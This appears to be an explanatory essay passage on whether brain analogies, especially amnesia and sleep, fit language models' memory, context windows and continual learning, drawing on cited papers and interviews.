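Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a model and a brain share a mechanism. If a match between them is 90% likely with a shared mechanism and 80% likely without one, finding it raises that chance only to 53%. If a match is only 10% likely without a shared mechanism, finding it raises the chance to 90%. A good prediction is therefore one that would probably fail if the analogy were wrong. This is why it was useful to predict that a damaged model would not share patients' errors in the sounds of words.

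A baseline estimates how likely a result would be if the analogy were wrong. Guest and Martin mention a 2021 paper titled "Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price". Two quantities that drift slowly over time often correlate by accident, so a researcher who finds such a correlation should check how often unrelated data would produce one. For language models, the unrelated data can come from an untrained network or from sentence positions, which accounted for much of the early brain scores.

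An analogy can be worth testing even when it hardly raises the probability of its conclusion. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that meperidine might also relieve pain, and tests on animals and then people showed that it did. The curled tails were a good reason to run the tests, but only the results justified giving the drug to patients.

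### Removing the brain words

In *Brains as Computers*, Brette treats a word as a metaphor if people struggle to say exactly what it refers to in the new setting. For example, someone who says that the brain runs a program has to explain who wrote it. The same test applies to brain words used about language models. An argument about "the model's memory" may still hold if "the weights" or "the text in the prompt" can replace that phrase throughout. If neither can, "memory" has probably changed meaning partway through.

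Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that describing language models in human terms was common and becoming more common. They accept that these terms are often useful, but argue that the assumptions behind them can hold research back. One such assumption is that a model must reason in natural language, although a network can also take extra reasoning steps without writing any words.

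### A worked example: the patient who cannot form new memories

In 1953 a surgeon removed the inner parts of both of Henry Molaison's temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, to treat the 27-year-old's severe epilepsy. Afterwards Molaison could hold a conversation but soon forgot having had it. Doctors call this anterograde amnesia. People have compared language models with such patients since at least January 2023, when the computer scientist Boaz Barak likened ChatGPT to the hero of the film *Memento*, who has amnesia and relies on notes, photographs and tattoos (*Memento and Large Language Models*, 2023).

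The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made a similar comparison in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). He called the knowledge in a model's weights a "hazy recollection" of its training text, and compared the text in its context window to working memory. He then went through the brain parts that models might already have counterparts for and asked, "where's the hippocampus?" He said that people seem to move the day's events into long-term memory as they sleep, and that models have no equivalent.

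Written out, the comparison looks like this. The context window is the maximum amount of text that a model can take in at once.

| | Patient such as Molaison | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Likeness | Keeps most memories from before the damage | Keeps what training stored in its weights |
| Likeness | Can keep a little in mind for a short time | Can use the text in its context window |
| Likeness | Loses today's conversation | Weights normally stay the same after a conversation |
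| Difference | Forgets within moments when distracted | Can read back the whole conversation while it fits |
| Difference | Must remember to consult notes | Software can add notes to every prompt |
| Difference | Doctors cannot repair the damage | Developers can retrain or replace the model |
| Conclusion | Can rarely do skilled office work | Cannot learn a job? |

According to Patel, the weights of Llama 3 70B have room for about 0.07 bits per token of training text, while the model stores about 320 kilobytes for each token in its context window, 35 million times as much. These figures measure storage space, not useful information, but they help explain why, as Karpathy observed, a model answers questions about a book much better when the relevant chapter is in its context window.

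Molaison couldn't form lasting memories of events, but he could learn a skill, and he had also lost some memories from before the operation, so the usual description of such patients needs correcting. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes anterograde amnesia as an inability to form new memories that leaves old ones intact. In 1962 the psychologist Brenda Milner reported that Molaison got better over three days at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror, although each day he had no memory of having done it before. A model with fixed weights doesn't learn even skills from its conversations, since it starts each one exactly as it started the last.

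The likeness is partly in behaviour and partly, at a very coarse level, in organisation, with two stores and nothing that moves information from one to the other. It isn't physical, because nobody removed anything from the model. Karpathy himself said that he is "very careful to make analogies to animals", because evolution produced animals and imitation of human text produced the models. He also doubts that engineers should try to copy the brain.

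### What the amnesia comparison predicts

A test of the analogy is whether forgetting conversations will stop models from doing long or skilled work. The forgetting itself doesn't test it, because developers designed models that way. Karpathy said that nobody would hire the agents of 2025 as interns, partly because "You can't just tell them something and they'll remember it." He expected fixing their various problems to take about a decade.

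Applying Bartha's test means asking why amnesia makes such work so difficult. The main reason is that the patient doesn't have the right information at the right moment. An employer doesn't care whether the information is in the hippocampus, the cortex or a notebook, as long as the employee can use it in time. A patient reads slowly and may not know that a note exists, whereas software can put pages of notes in front of a model before it begins. The link between the disorder and the conclusion is therefore weakest at this point, where models and patients differ most.

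Barak's example shows this on a small scale. ChatGPT had no information about the 2022 World Cup final, so its poem about the final could have described any match. When he added a short summary to the prompt, the poem mentioned Messi and Mbappé. He also pointed out that a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, can do calculations of any length while reading one square of its tape at a time. A limited context is therefore no barrier in principle to long calculations, provided the system can correct its errors.

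When Barak wrote, the prompt and the answer together could not exceed 2,048 tokens. *Are we in a continual learning overhang* gives a later figure of 128,000, about the length of a 300-page book, and context windows of a million tokens followed. *You Exist In The Long Context* argues that many early criticisms of language models were about their small context windows, though the critics didn't know it. It was a mistake to conclude from GPT-3's amnesia that language models in general could not follow a long document, because the limit on window size was temporary.

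The strongest case against the predicted limit comes from a 2026 forum post, *When Memories Get Good*. In its scheme, a model ends each task by writing brief notes for its next copy to read, along with longer documents that the copy can look up. If the context window holds a million tokens and a task needs half of them, the other half is free for notes. A model that writes 1,000 tokens of notes per task and does ten tasks a day would fill that space in 50 days. By then the developer may have released a new model, which can inherit the notes and shorten them. The post admits that the numbers are invented and that notes don't work very well yet, because a model has to guess what a copy without its experience will need. Some models also bring up notes where they don't belong.

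Models have since proved conjectures that mathematicians had left open for decades, so whatever memory those systems had was enough for long and original work. But a mathematician can write down everything a proof depends on, while an employee also learns, often without noticing, which colleague to ask and which rules nobody follows. To test whether notes can replace this kind of learning, researchers could give a model the same hundred jobs from one company, in order, under three conditions: with its own notes, with equally long notes from a different company, and with no notes. If the model improves only with its own notes, those notes are partly serving as memory.

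*LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* uses the same comparison to make nearly the opposite forecast. It predicts that companies will give their agents memory, because people with severe amnesia are hard to employ for knowledge work. It also argues that such agents may acquire new beliefs and behaviours as they work. If so, safety tests before release would show only how an agent behaves at the start.

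### A different diagnosis

One could also give a model new memories by training it on each new fact. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) tried this with twenty facts, one after another. After training on varied examples of each fact, the model's accuracy on questions that required using or combining the facts fell from 83.3% to 73.9%. Its average benchmark accuracy fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. Molaison's scores on intelligence tests, by contrast, did not fall after his operation.

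The errors also suggest a different problem from his. In another version, the training simply repeated a statement of each fact, and the model later failed every strict question about some of the facts. Yet the statements of facts it could no longer use correctly had typically kept 69% of their gain in log-probability from training. About two-thirds of its wrong answers about the facts it failed completely contained material from a fact it had learned later. The model had stored something about the earlier facts, but later ones disrupted its answers, so "interference" is a better diagnosis than "amnesia".

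The remedy depends on the diagnosis. Engineers can already build a path from a model's context to its weights, and NVIDIA has described a method by which a model compresses the text it is reading into its weights. That would be enough if the missing path were the only problem. The harder problem is protecting what the weights already contain, which researchers call avoiding catastrophic forgetting.

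Behrouz and colleagues describe a procedure they call sleep. The model gains new weights and trains them to reproduce what its faster-changing parts have learned, so that the old weights can stay unchanged. Then, in a "dreaming" stage, it trains on text it has generated. They report that their experiments support the method. But crediting the analogy with sleep would require a control model with the same number of extra weights and the same amount of extra training, but a training schedule not based on sleep.

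Opinions vary about how soon engineers will solve the problem. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Jessy Lin of the company Engram says that models are limited more by their ability to learn about new situations than by their raw intelligence. Both work at companies trying to build such learning, so they are well informed but hardly neutral.

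Without the brain words, the original argument is that a program with fixed weights and a limited input cannot learn a job. That doesn't follow, because other software can save what the program needs and return it later. The argument does support a narrower, useful conclusion, which readers can understand without knowing about Molaison. The program will tend to repeat a mistake in a new conversation unless someone retrains it or supplies the correction.

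### Dismissing an ability because people do it differently

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a model lacks an ability if it doesn't exercise it the way people do. In their example, a network that has learned a general method of addition can add, even if no person uses that method, while a network that has only memorised a list of sums can't, because it fails on sums that aren't on the list. By this standard, a model's notes in a file count as memory if it can use them in situations other than the ones it wrote them for, even though human memory works differently.

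Millière and Rathkopf also describe "auxiliary oversight", which is overlooking a reason for a failure that is unrelated to the ability being tested. In one study, people did better than models at matching subjects with verbs in nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples in the prompt, they did as well as people or better. Testing a model without its usual notes can be unfair in the same way if the aim is to judge the product a company would use rather than the model alone.

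Critics may also compare a model with an ideal person. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses this habit, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner named "anthropofabulation". People forget most of what they read, so a fair comparison for a model with imperfect notes is an employee a month after a training course, rather than someone who remembers all of it.

Millière and Rathkopf accept human abilities as a place to start looking, but not as a condition that every mind must meet, even though people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language. This seems right for deciding whether a model has an ability. It is less helpful for predicting where the ability will fail, because a different method may fail in different places. An unfamiliar mechanism is therefore a reason to test a model under more conditions than one would use for a person.

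An explanation that excuses a model's failure should be testable, or people could excuse every failure. For example, Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found that models did worse on letter puzzles when the alphabet was scrambled, and took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled puzzles required counting, which the models did badly without a tool. Researchers can test this explanation by giving a model a program that counts and seeing whether it then solves the puzzles. If it still fails, counting was not the only obstacle.
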